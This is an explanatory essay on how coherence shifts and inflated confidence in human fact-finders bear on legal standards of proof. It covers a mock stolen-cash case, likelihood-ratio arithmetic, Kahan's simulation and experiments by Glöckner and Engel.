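# Coherence shifts, inflated confidence and the standard of proof

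## Standards of proof and how evidence is re-rated during a decision

A standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be before the law allows a judge or juror, known as the fact-finder, to accept a claim as true. Courts need one because fact-finders must decide disputed cases even though the evidence is usually incomplete and contradictory. In the United States and other common-law countries, the standard is much stricter for a criminal conviction than for an ordinary lawsuit. In France and Germany, a single standard, the judge's personal conviction, in principle covers both.

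Psychologists have studied how fact-finders reach verdicts, and their main finding is that people re-rate the evidence as they decide. They come to see evidence that fits the conclusion they are moving towards as stronger, and evidence that doesn't fit as weaker. Researchers call this a coherence shift. It could matter a good deal to the law, because it might make a fact-finder more convinced without any new evidence, and several legal formulas for the standard of proof depend on how convinced the fact-finder is.

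### The legal standards and their wording

American law has three standards of proof, which the legal scholar Engel (2008), in *Preponderance of the Evidence versus Intime Conviction*, takes from the Supreme Court's decision in *Addington v. Texas* (1979). Most civil suits require the plaintiff to prove her case by a "preponderance of the evidence". Pennsylvania judges explain this to jurors using a pair of scales, with the plaintiff's evidence in one pan and the defendant's in the other. The plaintiff wins if the scales tip even slightly her way. An intermediate standard, "clear and convincing evidence", applies to a limited number of civil matters with grave consequences for the defendant. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Courts in the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand also use this standard, but Pi, Parisi and Luppi (2019) observe that courts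 have been very reluctant to explain what it means.

When judges explain proof beyond a reasonable doubt, they mostly describe the juror's state of mind. Pennsylvania judges tell jurors that they must be as convinced of guilt as they would need to be to act without hesitation in an important matter of their own. The commentary to the state's instructions compares proof to warming a room to 75 degrees, where nobody can point to the 75th degree but people can sense when the room has reached it. In *Commonwealth v. Webster* (1850), the highest court of Massachusetts spoke of "an abiding conviction, to a moral certainty", and added that a strong probability was not enough. The model instruction of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, defines the standard as proof that leaves the fact-finder "firmly convinced". The experiments in *Defendant Should Have the Last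 Word* (Engel, Glöckner and Timme, 2017) gave participants that wording. The image of scales describes the evidence instead, so it makes more sense to tell a juror that she has misread the scales than that she is wrong about being firmly convinced.

The continental standard, *intime conviction*, is explicitly a state of mind. Under article 353 of the French Code of Criminal Procedure, in the English version that Engel quotes, judges need not explain how they became convinced and have no set rules for weighing evidence. They search their conscience and answer one question: "Are you personally convinced?" Under section 286 of the German Code of Civil Procedure, the court decides on "its personal conviction" whether a factual claim is true, and Engel cites section 261 of the Code of Criminal Procedure for the same standard in criminal cases. In its leading decision, known as *Anastasia*, Germany's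 Federal Court of Justice held that even a very high probability is not enough. The judge may start with doubts but must overcome them.

These texts may not describe what courts actually do. The American scholars Kevin Clermont and Emily Sherwin called the continental law of evidence "downright bizarre" for requiring so much proof in civil suits. Michele Taruffo, an Italian critic, answered that they had relied on scattered remarks by mostly French writers without checking court practice, and that *intime conviction* is not the same as proof beyond reasonable doubt. Scholars also dispute whether a state of mind can serve as a standard at all. *Laudan's Error. Reasonable Doubt and Acquittals of Guilty People* summarises the philosopher Larry Laudan's complaint that the reasonable-doubt formula turns evidential support into subjective confidence.

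### A threshold from the costs of error

A standard of proof can also be thought of as a threshold, the probability of guilt above which convicting does less expected harm than acquitting.

Let *p* be the probability that the defendant is guilty. Set the harm of acquitting a guilty person at 1 and the harm of convicting an innocent one at *k*, and let correct verdicts cost nothing. A conviction goes wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected harm is *k*(1 − *p*). An acquittal goes wrong with probability *p*, so its expected harm is *p*. Convicting is the better choice when

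*k*(1 − *p*) < *p*, that is, when *p* > *k*/(*k* + 1).

If the two errors are equally bad, *k* is 1 and the threshold is 0.5, which fits the preponderance standard. The *Addington* court said that the parties share the risk of error roughly equally under that standard. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold is 10/11, or about 0.91. If it is 19 times as bad, the threshold is 0.95.

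Engel notes that some writers would also give weight to correct convictions and correct acquittals. The formula still holds if *k* is read as how much better it is to acquit an innocent person than to convict him, divided by how much better it is to convict a guilty person than to acquit him. With a threshold of 0.91, one in eleven of the defendants who only just reach it would be innocent. The rate among all convicts could be lower, because most convictions may rest on stronger evidence.

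The formula is a theorist's reconstruction, and under both *Webster* and *Anastasia* a bare probability is not sufficient. It is useful here because it separates the threshold, which depends on the harms, from *p*, which ought to depend on the evidence alone. The legal wordings do not distinguish the two. A fact-finder can compare the threshold only with her own sense of how probable guilt is.

### The case of the stolen cash

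Several experiments on coherence shifts use versions of the same mock criminal case, which the legal scholar and psychologist Dan Simon and his colleagues created. Engel and colleagues print a German adaptation in full. Hans H., a construction manager at a building firm, is accused of taking €5,200 in cash from the company safe. A timer shows that someone last opened the safe at 19:14.

The evidence that points to guilt (inculpating evidence) is as follows:

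- Only eight people, Hans among them, could use the safe.
- A technician who had come to repair the photocopier saw a man hurry out of the accounts office at about 19:15. The next day he identified Hans and said he was "at least 99%" certain, having seen him in the office once or twice before.
- A camera recorded a white car leaving the front of the building at 19:17. Hans drives a white car of the same make, and a private detective estimates that such cars make up 0.01% of those in the area.
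- The day after the money disappeared, Hans paid off a bank loan of €4,870.
- At 18, sixteen years earlier, he was convicted of an attempted break-in.

Other evidence is exculpating. A manager named Silvia saw Hans at 20:00 at a school across town, in smart clothes that he had not worn at work. She estimates that the drive takes 45 to 50 minutes at that hour. Hans says he had borrowed the money for his sister-in-law, who runs a flower shop and repaid him in cash, so there is no receipt. His boss testifies that Hans is a father of two and that the firm gave him an office job when his back began to hurt. Two further items could support either side. Colleagues found Hans hard-working but distant and sometimes grumpy. He also often stayed late at the office after a quarrel over expenses had cost him a promotion, which could mean that he held a grudge or that he was making up for his mistake.

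Participants give a verdict and say how certain they are of it. They also estimate the probability that Hans took the money and name the lowest probability at which they would convict.

### Odds and likelihood ratios

Measuring how far a person's reading of such a case departs from the evidence requires a way to combine the evidence. The usual way is to use odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 0.91, for example, is odds of about 10 to 1. The threshold is also simpler in odds, since conviction requires odds of guilt above *k* to 1.

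Each item of evidence has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the item is if the claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the initial odds that the claim is true by each item's likelihood ratio gives the updated odds. This assumes that the items don't depend on one another once we know whether the claim is true.

In this calculation for the safe example, every figure is invented except the number of people, eight. If all eight are equally suspect at the start, the odds that Hans is guilty are 1 to 7. Suppose the technician would pick out Hans 70% of the time if Hans was the man he saw and 10% of the time if it was somebody else. The likelihood ratio is 7, and the odds rise to 1 to 1. If a thief is ten times as likely as an innocent man to clear his debts the next day, the odds rise to 10 to 1. If Silvia's sighting is four times as probable when Hans is innocent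 as when he is guilty, its likelihood ratio is 1/4, and the odds fall to 2.5 to 1, a probability of 0.71. These odds are below *k* = 10, so Hans goes free.

The probability of guilt can depend heavily on the likelihood ratio assigned to the car, so what the evidence supports in this case is less fixed than a single percentage suggests. Engel and colleagues report that in their version the probability of guilt is above 99.9%. The car alone could produce a figure that high. If an innocent explanation requires a random local car, the likelihood ratio is 10,000, which turns odds of 1 to 7 into more than 1,400 to 1. But Hans worked in that building and had driven his car there that morning. If he was innocent but stayed late, he might well have been on the recording too, in which case the ratio is far smaller.

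The order of the items makes no difference in this procedure, and an item's weight doesn't depend on the odds when it arrives. Silvia's sighting is worth 1/4 whether Hans looks guilty or innocent at that point. In a coherence shift, however, an item's weight changes to fit the verdict the person is leaning toward.

### How the conclusion changes the evidence

The standard explanation of the shifts is a model called parallel constraint satisfaction, which Simon and Read (2023) describe in full in *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning*. The model represents a decision as a network in which every item of evidence and every possible conclusion is a node. Each node's level of activation stands for how strongly the person accepts that item or conclusion. Positive links join nodes that go together, such as "the technician recognised the right man" and "Hans did it", and negative links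 join rivals, such as "Hans did it" and "Hans did not do it".

Activation runs along the links in both directions. Evidence strengthens the conclusion it supports. As that conclusion gains strength, it passes activation back to its evidence and suppresses the rival conclusion, which weakens the rival's evidence. The cycle repeats until the network settles. *The Coherence Effect* (Simon, Stenstrom and Read, 2015) describes the elements as having separated by then into a strong set and a weak set. Simon and Read hold that people start the reasoning consciously, but that this cycle runs automatically and mostly outside awareness. They add that firmly held beliefs move less than tentative ones.

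"Settling" has an exact meaning. The coherence of a network is

½ Σ*ᵢ* Σ*ⱼ* *wᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ*,

where *xᵢ* and *xⱼ* are the activations of two nodes and *wᵢⱼ* is the weight of the link between them. (The half is there because the sum counts each pair twice.) The network changes its activations until this total is as high as it can get. A toy version has four nodes: the identification, linked at +1 to "guilty"; the school sighting, linked at +1 to "not guilty"; and a link of −1 between the two verdicts. With every node at 0.5, an undecided state, the total is 0.25. Raise the identification and "guilty" to 0.9, lower the other two to −0.1, and it is 0.91. The mirror image, with the school sighting and "not guilty" on top, also scores 0.91. Either lopsided state beats the undecided one, and a small initial advantage can settle which of them the network reaches.

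Modest shifts can have a large combined effect on the odds. A fact-finder who leans towards guilt might rate the technician's identification at 14 instead of 7, and the school sighting at 1/2 instead of 1/4, perhaps because a hurried man could beat the traffic. The odds that Hans is guilty are then 10 to 1 instead of 2.5 to 1. A fact-finder who leans towards innocence and halves both ratios ends at 0.625 to 1. The two put the probability of guilt at 0.91 and 0.38 on the same evidence. The Cultural Cognition Project, a research group at Yale Law School, built a simulation on this idea, in which the decision-maker overvalues evidence in proportion to her confidence in one outcome.

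Experimenters detect coherence shifts by asking for the same judgements twice. Participants first rate each point in an unrelated vignette, for instance whether a woman who is 99% certain has correctly identified the man who left flowers on a colleague's desk. Later they decide the legal case and rate the matching points in it. Simon and Holyoak (2002), in *Structural Dynamics of Cognition*, describe an early example, a libel suit over a message that an investor had posted about a failing company. Two of the disputed points were whether the message had caused the collapse and whether the Internet is more like a newspaper or a telephone system. These points are unrelated, and people's answers to them in the vignettes had a weak negative correlation (−0.30). Simon and Read report that the correlation was 0.53 after the verdict.

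Some movement of this kind is reasonable. If the car and the loan make it more likely that Hans was the thief, they also make it more likely that the technician picked the right man. The error is to then count the identification as stronger evidence than it was, because the car and the loan are then counted twice. Ratings of general beliefs are a cleaner test, since nothing about one defendant should change anyone's view of how well people recognise a face they have seen once or twice. Read, Snow and Simon (2003), in *Constraint Satisfaction Processes in Social Reasoning*, asked about such beliefs in a murder case that reuses the technician's identification. Of 334 participants, 36% convicted. Ratings of the facts had moved towards guilt among those who convicted and towards innocence among those who acquitted. General beliefs shifted in the same two directions, though less. The change of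 setting from flowers to murder would not alone explain movement in opposite directions. In a companion study about whether a dating couple would marry, ratings of the facts shifted but general beliefs did not, so the effect on beliefs is less dependable.

There is also evidence that something outside the case can trigger the process. Simon, Stenstrom and Read had participants judge a student accused of cheating in an exam, and told half of them that a drunken driver had killed her brother. Those participants felt more sympathy for her and read the ambiguous facts as more favourable to her. Simon and Read simulated these cheating cases with a computer network, and its final activations correlated at 0.68 with the participants' average ratings, so the network matched the ratings fairly well but was far from a complete account of them.

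Coherence shifts can affect whether the evidence meets the standard of proof only if people re-rate it before the verdict, rather than afterwards to feel better about their decision. Simon and Holyoak therefore designed some of their experiments to check whether the shift comes before the verdict. *Can We Trust Intuitive Jurors?* (Glöckner and Engel, 2013) mentions that the effect is also called "predecisional information distortion". In *The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories*, Simon, Snow and Read (2004) found that when participants switched their preferred verdict, their view of the facts switched with it.

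## The argument that rising confidence weakens the standard of proof

A fact-finder who reassesses the evidence before reaching her verdict may become convinced enough to convict even when the case falls short of the standard of proof.

Simon (2004), in *A Third View of the Black Box*, presented the psychology of coherence shifts to lawyers. For more than a century, legal scholars had divided into rationalists, who hold that judges and jurors reason from facts and rules to a verdict, and critics, who doubt that the stated reasons have much effect on the verdict. Simon argued that many legal decisions fit neither description, because the fact-finder's view of the facts and her verdict influence each other, and she ends up with "inflated support" for her decision. He thinks trial doctrine contains systematic errors because it rests on a mistaken picture of this process.

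The fact-finder in this account isn't looking for an excuse to convict, and she is being truthful when she tells the court that she is firmly convinced.

### The four premises

Applied to the standard of proof, the argument has four premises:

- Fact-finders apply the standard by checking whether they are confident enough.
- Reaching a decision makes them more confident.
- The rise in confidence does not track the truth.
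- The rise comes before they compare their confidence with the threshold, and they don't notice it.

If all of these hold, a fact-finder can sincerely believe that the prosecution has met the standard when it has not. The problem is that coherence shifts cause confidence inflation, which is confidence higher than the evidence supports.

Whether fact-finders apply the standard as a threshold on confidence is partly a legal question. Instructions such as "firmly convinced" come close to requiring this, but the law could have developed differently. *The dynamics of reasonable doubt* (Scurich, 2012) traces the phrase "moral certainty" to the seventeenth-century philosopher John Wilkins, who meant a certainty from which "no one without a prejudice would dissent". Wilkins's test depends on what other people would conclude, so a case that evenly divides fair-minded people fails it, even if each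 of them feels sure.

Whether the premise holds is also an empirical question, because jurors may not follow the instruction. In three studies, Scurich inferred the threshold that mock jurors were using as the trial went on. The threshold fell when an item of evidence made guilt more likely and rose when an item made guilt less likely, so it may not be fixed. Simon's argument doesn't need a fixed threshold, though, because conviction becomes even easier if the threshold drops as guilt comes to look more probable.

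The claim that reaching a decision raises confidence is empirical. Re-rating alone doesn't establish it, since a person could re-rate several items and still report modest confidence. The network model predicts a rise because it settles with one conclusion strongly accepted and its rival largely rejected. Testing the claim requires asking people how certain they are, as several experiments have done.

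The argument requires only that confidence rises by more than the evidence justifies, mainly in cases where the evidence is mixed. It would be wrong to make the stronger claim that confidence has nothing to do with truth. Simon and Read describe coherence as a "value-neutral property". The process moves towards whichever conclusion fits together best, with no separate check on whether that conclusion is correct. But they also consider the process "overwhelmingly adaptive" and believe that most human reasoning reaches appropriate conclusions this way. If nearly all the evidence points to Hans, the most coherent story is that Hans did it, and that story is probably true.

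Evenly divided cases give some support to the weaker claim. Suppose that half of a group believe that Hans took the money, half believe that he didn't, and each person is 90% sure of their belief. Half of them are wrong, whatever Hans did, so their confidence in this case is 40 percentage points higher than their accuracy.

For a single fact-finder, the claim is not wholly empirical, because it requires a benchmark for what the evidence supports. Simon and Read propose three informal norms. A conclusion should rest only on relevant considerations, given their proper weight. The rating of an item should stay the same unless something logically relevant to it changes. Reasoning should run from the evidence to the conclusion, never backwards. A juror who trusts the technician more because she has come to think Hans guilty breaks the third norm. In practice the norms are less precise than they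 sound, because the other evidence against Hans justifies some change in her view of the technician.

The remaining premise is an empirical one about timing and awareness. Simon reports that participants in his early experiments with Holyoak re-rated the evidence both before and after openly committing to a decision, and that most of the change in their ratings came before. This counts against the idea that people merely justify a verdict they have already announced. It is weaker evidence about jurors who have privately decided but not yet announced a verdict, and a juror might ask herself whether she is sure enough at any time between those two points.

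Awareness matters because a fact-finder who noticed her confidence rising could allow for it, perhaps by reminding herself that she feels 97% sure but tends to get carried away. If she doesn't notice, her obvious safeguard is to go back over the evidence, but she now sees that evidence as supporting her conclusion. Simon and Read borrow a distinction from the psychologist Solomon Asch, who wrote that people change "the object of judgment" as well as their judgement of it. In those terms, the technician now strikes the juror as a reliable witness, and she is not aware of giving him extra credit.

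Simon later extended the account beyond the courtroom. His book *In Doubt* (2012) introduces the coherence effect in a chapter on police investigators, according to *Toward a more people-centered system of justice*, a review of the book. The problem is worse in investigations because, as Simon and Read note, people also tend to search for information that fits the conclusion they favour. A detective who settles on Hans early might never look for other white cars. The jury would then re-rate evidence that already leans one way, and even a careful jury could not recover what the detective didn't collect. Thomas (2012), in a review also titled *In Doubt*, calls the extended account a "unified theory of false convictions". That is a claim about what causes most wrongful convictions, which is much stronger than the claim that coherence shifts can cause some of them.

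### How small shifts compound

In a hypothetical case, the odds of guilt start even, and there are ten independent items of evidence. Six point to guilt, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, and four point to innocence, each with a ratio of 1/2. Together they make the odds of guilt 2⁶ × (1/2)⁴, or 4 to 1, which is a probability of 0.80. If conviction requires a probability of at least 0.95, the fact-finder should acquit.

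Now suppose she leans towards guilt and multiplies every ratio by 1.25, or leans towards innocence and divides every ratio by 1.25.

| Reading of the evidence | Each inculpating item | Each exculpating item | Odds of guilt | Probability of guilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 2 | 0.5 | 4 to 1 | 0.80 |
| Leaning towards guilt | 2.5 | 0.625 | about 37 to 1 | 0.97 |
| Leaning towards innocence | 1.6 | 0.4 | about 0.43 to 1 | 0.30 |

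Each change is small. An item with a ratio of 2 raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.67, and an item with a ratio of 2.5 raises it to 0.71. But ten such changes multiply the odds by 1.25¹⁰, or about 9.3, which moves the fact-finder past the threshold without any new evidence.

A factor of 1.25 is about one deciban, a unit Alan Turing used to measure the weight of evidence while working on German ciphers in the Second World War. Dan Kahan, a Yale law professor and member of the Cultural Cognition Project, explains the unit in the project's December 2014 blog post *Anyone who doesn’t agree must be a Marxist!* A ban is a likelihood ratio of 10, and a deciban is a tenth of a ban on a logarithmic scale, so ten deciban ratios multiply to 10. Turing judged that a deciban was roughly the smallest difference in weight that a person could perceive, though Kahan points out that he had only the codebreakers'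 experience to support this. If Turing was right, the fact-finder in the table crosses the threshold through ten changes that are each barely big enough for her to notice.

A threshold of 0.95 is odds of 19 to 1. A fact-finder who inflates the odds by a factor of 9.3 reaches 19 to 1 when the evidence supports only about 2 to 1, so her real threshold is about 0.67. By the formula that weighs the two kinds of error, that threshold makes sense if convicting an innocent person is only about twice as bad as acquitting a guilty one, rather than 19 times as bad.

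Among 100 defendants with evidence like this, about 80 would be guilty and 20 innocent, so most of the extra convictions would be correct. If a wrongful conviction is 19 times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, convicting all 100 does as much harm as 380 wrongful acquittals, whereas acquitting them all results in only 80. Somebody who thought the two errors equally bad would prefer to convict, because that produces 20 errors instead of 80. The objection to inflated confidence in criminal trials therefore depends on accepting that a wrongful conviction is much worse than a wrongful acquittal.

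If the shift per item stayed the same, longer trials would inflate confidence more, although people usually expect more evidence to make a verdict safer. With shifts of 1.25, even a balanced case passes odds of 19 to 1 once it has seven items on each side. However, the constant shift is an assumption, and a juror who hears fifty items may re-rate only the few she remembers best.

A court could in principle compensate by setting a higher standard. If every fact-finder inflated the odds by a factor of 9.3, an instruction that made them require odds of 177 to 1, a probability of 0.994, would restore the original standard. Such a correction might work, since Glöckner and Engel found that stricter instructions still change conviction rates. But the inflation would have to be about the same in every case. If it depends on accidents such as which witness testified first, no single adjustment will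 correct it.

### Kahan's simulation

Kahan modelled this accidental kind of inflation in *Modeling the incoherence of coherence based reasoning* (2016), a Cultural Cognition Project post accompanying a seminar on law and cognition. He calls the process a "rolling, recursive confirmation bias", in which the fact-finder weighs the early evidence fairly well and distorts the rest more and more as her confidence grows.

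Each simulated case has eight items of evidence. Four favour the prosecution, with likelihood ratios drawn at random between 1.05 and 20. The other four favour the defence, with ratios drawn from the reciprocals of that range, roughly 0.05 to 0.95. Kahan multiplied each ratio by a factor that depends on the fact-finder's current odds, so the further ahead one side is, the more the next item counts in its favour. He first generated 100 cases and then repeated the exercise 1,000 times.

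Biased updating produced fewer close cases than unbiased updating would. Even when the eight items should have cancelled out to odds of 1 to 1, the fact-finder could end up extremely confident in either side, depending on whose evidence came first.

The order effect is easier to follow with a gentler rule than Kahan's. Suppose the prosecution has four items of evidence, each with a ratio of 3, and the defence has four, each with a ratio of 1/3, so that they cancel exactly. The fact-finder weighs the first item correctly, but at every later item shifts the odds by an extra factor of 1.25 towards whichever side is ahead. If the prosecution presents all its evidence first, it stays ahead throughout and collects all seven bonuses. The final odds of guilt are 1.25⁷, or about 4.8 to 1, a probability of 0.83. If the defence goes first, the probability of guilt is 0.17. In Kahan's version the bonus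 also grows with the odds, so an early lead makes later bonuses larger and the final judgement more extreme.

His description of the bonus is inconsistent. He writes that the fact-finder overweights an item by one deciban for every one-unit increase in the odds, from 1:1 to 2:1 to 3:1 and so on. There are nine such steps between 1:1 and 10:1, and nine decibans multiply a ratio by about 8, yet he says that she overvalues the evidence by a factor of 2 at 10:1. The definition of a deciban in his 2014 post doesn't explain the difference. He may have added a tenth to the multiplier at each step, which would give roughly 2, but that is a different rule. The difference matters for an exculpating item with a ratio of 1/4 that arrives when the odds are 10:1. Doubling the ratio gives 1/2, which is still weak evidence of innocence, but multiplying it by 8 gives 2, so the fact-finder would count the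 item as evidence of guilt.

Kahan also concludes that the errors would produce many more false convictions than false acquittals in criminal cases. He sets proof beyond reasonable doubt at a probability of 0.95. If the evidence, fairly weighed, puts the probability of guilt at 0.60, the correct verdict is acquittal. A fact-finder whose confidence in guilt climbs to 0.97 convicts in error, but one whose confidence sinks to 0.10 still acquits correctly, despite misreading the evidence. A false acquittal occurs only when the evidence, fairly weighed, puts guilt above 0.95 and the fact-finder still ends up below it, perhaps because the defence's best evidence came early.

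Under the preponderance standard, extra confidence on the correct side of 0.5 does no damage. A plaintiff whose evidence supports 0.60 wins whether the fact-finder finishes at 0.60 or at 0.97. Errors arise only when the order of the evidence moves the fact-finder to the wrong side of 0.5. In the simulation, these errors are as likely to hurt plaintiffs as defendants because Kahan gives both sides evidence from mirror-image ranges. Real lawsuits may not be this evenly matched. In Germany, where a civil judge must also reach personal conviction, the same reasoning implies that inflated confidence would wrongly favour plaintiffs in ordinary lawsuits too.

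In the simulation, a "false conviction" is one that an unbiased fact-finder with the same evidence and the same threshold would not have reached. The simulated cases consist only of likelihood ratios, so no simulated defendant is actually guilty or innocent. The simulation therefore concerns departures from the standard of proof and does not estimate how many innocent people go to prison.

Kahan calls the simulation's numbers "ginned up for purposes of illustration" and says that nobody could set the parameters of such a model without a lot of guesswork. Since he builds the inflation in, the simulation can show what would follow from it but not whether it occurs in jurors, and the size of the effect depends on the rule he chose. He leaves open whether the laboratory findings apply to real jurors and whether professional judges would do better. He nevertheless thinks that a legal system relying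 on people who reason this way should inspire "grave doubts" about its accuracy, whatever the exact parameters. That seems too quick, since slight inflation would push very few cases over the threshold.

### Whether rules of evidence could correct the effect

Courts already try to protect jurors from some of their own mistakes. A judge might exclude Hans's old conviction for attempted break-in, for fear that jurors would make too much of it. Kahan calls this approach "cognitive fine-tuning" and believes it fails for coherence shifts. According to the Oxford Faculty of Law's *The 'Rules of Evidence' Impossibility Theorem*, the abstract of one of his lectures, a compelling item of valid evidence triggers the process. The more probative the item, the more likely it is to set off the re-rating of everything that follows, so judges would have to exclude the best evidence in the case to prevent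 the bias.

In the stolen-cash case, the technician's identification multiplied the odds of guilt by 7, using the invented ratios from earlier. Excluding it to avoid a possible skew in the other items would lower the probability of guilt from 0.71 to about 0.26. If Hans is guilty, that would discard some of the best evidence that he is.

Kahan's reasoning is persuasive about excluding evidence, but "impossibility" is a strong word for the rest. Strong evidence usually favours the correct side. If a case starts at even odds and the first item has a likelihood ratio of 20, the side it favours is correct about 95% of the time, and a fact-finder who then becomes too confident in that side will mostly be overconfident in a true conclusion. Most of the harm occurs when the other side has strong evidence too. Some procedures also leave all the evidence in. For example, a court could ask jurors to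 write down how much weight they give each item before they hear the next, although they might still re-rate it later. Simon was more hopeful than Kahan, arguing that once researchers have identified the psychological causes of trial errors, courts can introduce procedures that make the errors less likely.

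## The reply that a stricter standard still changes verdicts

A stricter standard of proof protects defendants only if fact-finders don't offset it by rating the evidence as stronger. Glöckner and Engel tested whether they do, and found that convictions fell when the standard rose. Their studies are therefore the main experimental reply to the argument that coherence shifts weaken the standard.

### Why a stricter standard might change nothing

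The fact-finder described earlier has ten items of evidence that together support odds of guilt of 4 to 1. Under the preponderance standard, she can find against the defendant without re-rating any of them. With a criminal threshold of 0.95, or 19 to 1, she has to multiply the odds by 4.75, which she can do by shifting each item towards guilt by a factor of only about 1.17. If she leans towards guilt, and her view of the evidence keeps changing until the case feels strong enough, she will convict under either standard, and the only difference will be that she rates the defence's evidence lower under the stricter one.

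The worry comes from an experiment that Simon reported in his 2004 article. Participants rated the same points first in vignettes and then in a criminal case, on a scale from −5 to +5, with a reminder that the standard was proof beyond reasonable doubt. Engel reprints the averages:

| Verdict | Type of evidence | Rating before | Rating after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convicted | Inculpating | 1.47 | 1.90 | +0.43 |
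| Convicted | Exculpating | 1.18 | −0.94 | −2.12 |
| Acquitted | Inculpating | 1.02 | 0.02 | −1.00 |
| Acquitted | Exculpating | 1.04 | 1.57 | +0.53 |

Both groups raised their ratings of the evidence for their own verdict by about half a point, but the convicters lowered their ratings of the evidence against it by twice as much as the acquitters did. Engel considers this the most troubling result in the literature. On one reading, he writes, the only effect of the stricter standard is that people discount conflicting evidence more strongly. A juror who wants to convict must first dismiss the exculpating evidence, whereas a juror who acquits can still accept some of the prosecution's case.

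These numbers only weakly support the worry. Simon told Engel that the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, so it could be due to chance. Every participant also worked under the same standard, so nobody can tell whether the standard contributed to the difference. The exculpating items may just have been easier to doubt, in which case convicters would have discounted them as heavily under the laxer standard of a civil suit.

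### Verdicts under the two instructions

The direct test is to change the standard and keep the evidence the same. Engel reported in 2008 that he and Glöckner had run three studies with 238 participants in total. In two of them, they gave two groups the same evidence but different instructions, translated from American jury instructions. They told one group to convict only if guilt was beyond reasonable doubt, and the other to decide against the defendant if the preponderance of the evidence was against her. No real court would apply the second instruction to a theft from a safe, but using it here meant that only the standard differed between the groups.

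The stricter instruction led to fewer convictions. In the published version, Glöckner and Engel conclude that the American instructions move conviction rates in the intended direction and that coherence shifts do not undermine them.

In an experiment at Erfurt, all but one of the participants who convicted put the probability of guilt above 50%. Some participants acquitted despite putting it above 50%, and all of them had received the reasonable-doubt instruction, not the preponderance instruction. A stricter standard is supposed to have this effect, so that a juror who thinks it 70% likely that Hans took the money still acquits him. If shifts always grew to meet the standard, nobody would have acquitted in this way, because anyone who leaned towards guilt would have kept re-rating until she could convict.

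Some participants convicted under the reasonable-doubt instruction at a probability of guilt that Engel finds "disturbingly low", though most required a higher probability than the preponderance group did. People may also have adjusted their estimates to suit their verdicts. For example, someone who acquitted under a preponderance instruction might avoid reporting a 60% probability of guilt because it would contradict the verdict.

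Other experiments on instructions have had mixed results. In the working-paper version of their study, Simon, Snow and Read found that changing the standard changed the verdicts but not the pattern of coherence shifts. In 1985, Dorothy Kagehiro and W. Clark Stanton compared legal definitions of the standards with quantified ones and found that the legal definitions had little effect on verdicts. Glöckner and Engel cite that result as early support for the worry they set out to test, but it doesn't show that coherence shifts were responsible. Mock jurors who didn't understand the difference between "clear and convincing" and "preponderance" would have produced the same result.

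A small change of wording can also work against the defendant. *Testing the Impact of Criminal Jury Instructions on Verdicts* reports that 16% of mock jurors convicted after a proper instruction on reasonable doubt. The conviction rate was 29% among others who read the same case and the same instruction with an added direction "not to search for doubt" but "to search for the truth". The same researchers replicated the effect in a second study. Mock jurors evidently respond to what the judge tells them, which counts against the idea that re-rating cancels every instruction. But a single sentence nearly doubled the conviction rate without formally changing the standard, so the protection the standard gives defendants seems fragile.

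American courts revise this wording. Colorado rewrote its model instruction in 2022 to mention a "real possibility" that the defendant is not guilty. According to *The effect of jury instructions on verdict thresholds and guilt perception*, critics fear that the phrase lowers the prosecution's burden, presumably because a juror might dismiss a reasonable doubt that seems too slight to be a real possibility.

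### How the standard affected the re-rating

In the German experiments, as in Simon's, people who convicted showed larger coherence shifts overall than people who acquitted. This need not revive the worry, because Engel traces the difference to how participants treated the incriminating evidence. They devalued it less under the reasonable-doubt instruction than under the preponderance instruction, so acquittals under the stricter standard involved smaller shifts, and the shifts of those who convicted looked large by comparison.

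A plausible reason is that a participant who acquits Hans under the preponderance instruction has to think he probably didn't take the money, which is hard to believe while the technician still seems reliable. Under the reasonable-doubt instruction, she can keep trusting the technician and say that his evidence isn't enough. Engel calls this acquitting "for want of evidence" and thinks it is exactly what a stricter legal standard is meant to achieve.

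His statistical support for the pattern is weak. The one regression result he reports is for participants who convicted. For them the conflicting evidence is the exculpating evidence, so the result does little to explain why acquitters did not reassess the prosecution's evidence. Its p-value is also 0.09, above the 5% level he describes as the convention in the social sciences. If Simon, Snow and Read were right that the standard leaves the pattern of shifts unchanged, the German pattern may not be general. The reply to the original worry requires only that shifts don't grow enough to cancel the stricter standard.

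Engel suggests how the network model could accommodate a standard of proof. The network settles in the same way under any instruction, but the fact-finder then requires a certain gap between the activation of the preferred verdict and that of its rival, and a stricter standard requires a larger gap. In the toy network described earlier, "guilty" finished at 0.9 and "not guilty" at −0.1, a gap of 1.0. If, for illustration, the preponderance instruction required a gap of 0.3 and the reasonable-doubt instruction required a gap of 1.2, a fact-finder with the same view of the evidence would convict under the first and acquit under the second.

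This works only if the final gap depends on how strong the evidence was to begin with. The toy network scores equally well in either lopsided state. If it nearly always ended in one of them, requiring a gap of 0.3 would stop almost no convictions, and requiring a gap of 1.2 would stop them all. Engel recognises this problem and writes that the law's rules work only if the process sometimes fails to reach a conclusion, so that the burden of proof decides the case. Some Erfurt participants acquitted despite thinking guilt likely, which is some evidence that this happens.

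He gives the same explanation in terms of the story model, a theory by the psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie in which jurors arrange the evidence into a narrative and accept it if it covers the evidence, is coherent and has no good rival. Under a stricter standard, jurors may demand more on each of these criteria. The prosecution's story about Hans does not easily explain how he could be across town at 20:00 in different clothes. A juror might overlook that in a civil suit but acquit because of it in a criminal trial.

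### The insensitivity to stated probabilities

Another result is harder for Glöckner and Engel to reconcile with a working standard of proof. They altered the probabilities stated in the case while keeping the overall set of facts the same. They call the alterations "massive", yet conviction rates did not change.

The white car in the stolen-cash case shows how much such a figure should matter. If the car on the recording was either Hans's or a random local one, the detective's figure of 0.01% puts the odds of guilt above 1,400 to 1. A figure of 10% would put them at about 1.4 to 1, a probability of 0.59. On this evidence alone, a fact-finder with a threshold of 0.95 should convict in the first case and acquit in the second. A fact-finder who is equally likely to convict in both cases isn't comparing the strength of this evidence with the standard.

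A standard of proof has to make verdicts depend on the evidence as well as on the instruction. Participants in these studies responded to the instruction but ignored a large change in the evidence, at least when the change was expressed as a number. A court could reduce convictions by giving such jurors a stricter instruction, but the extra acquittals would not necessarily go to the defendants with the weakest cases against them.

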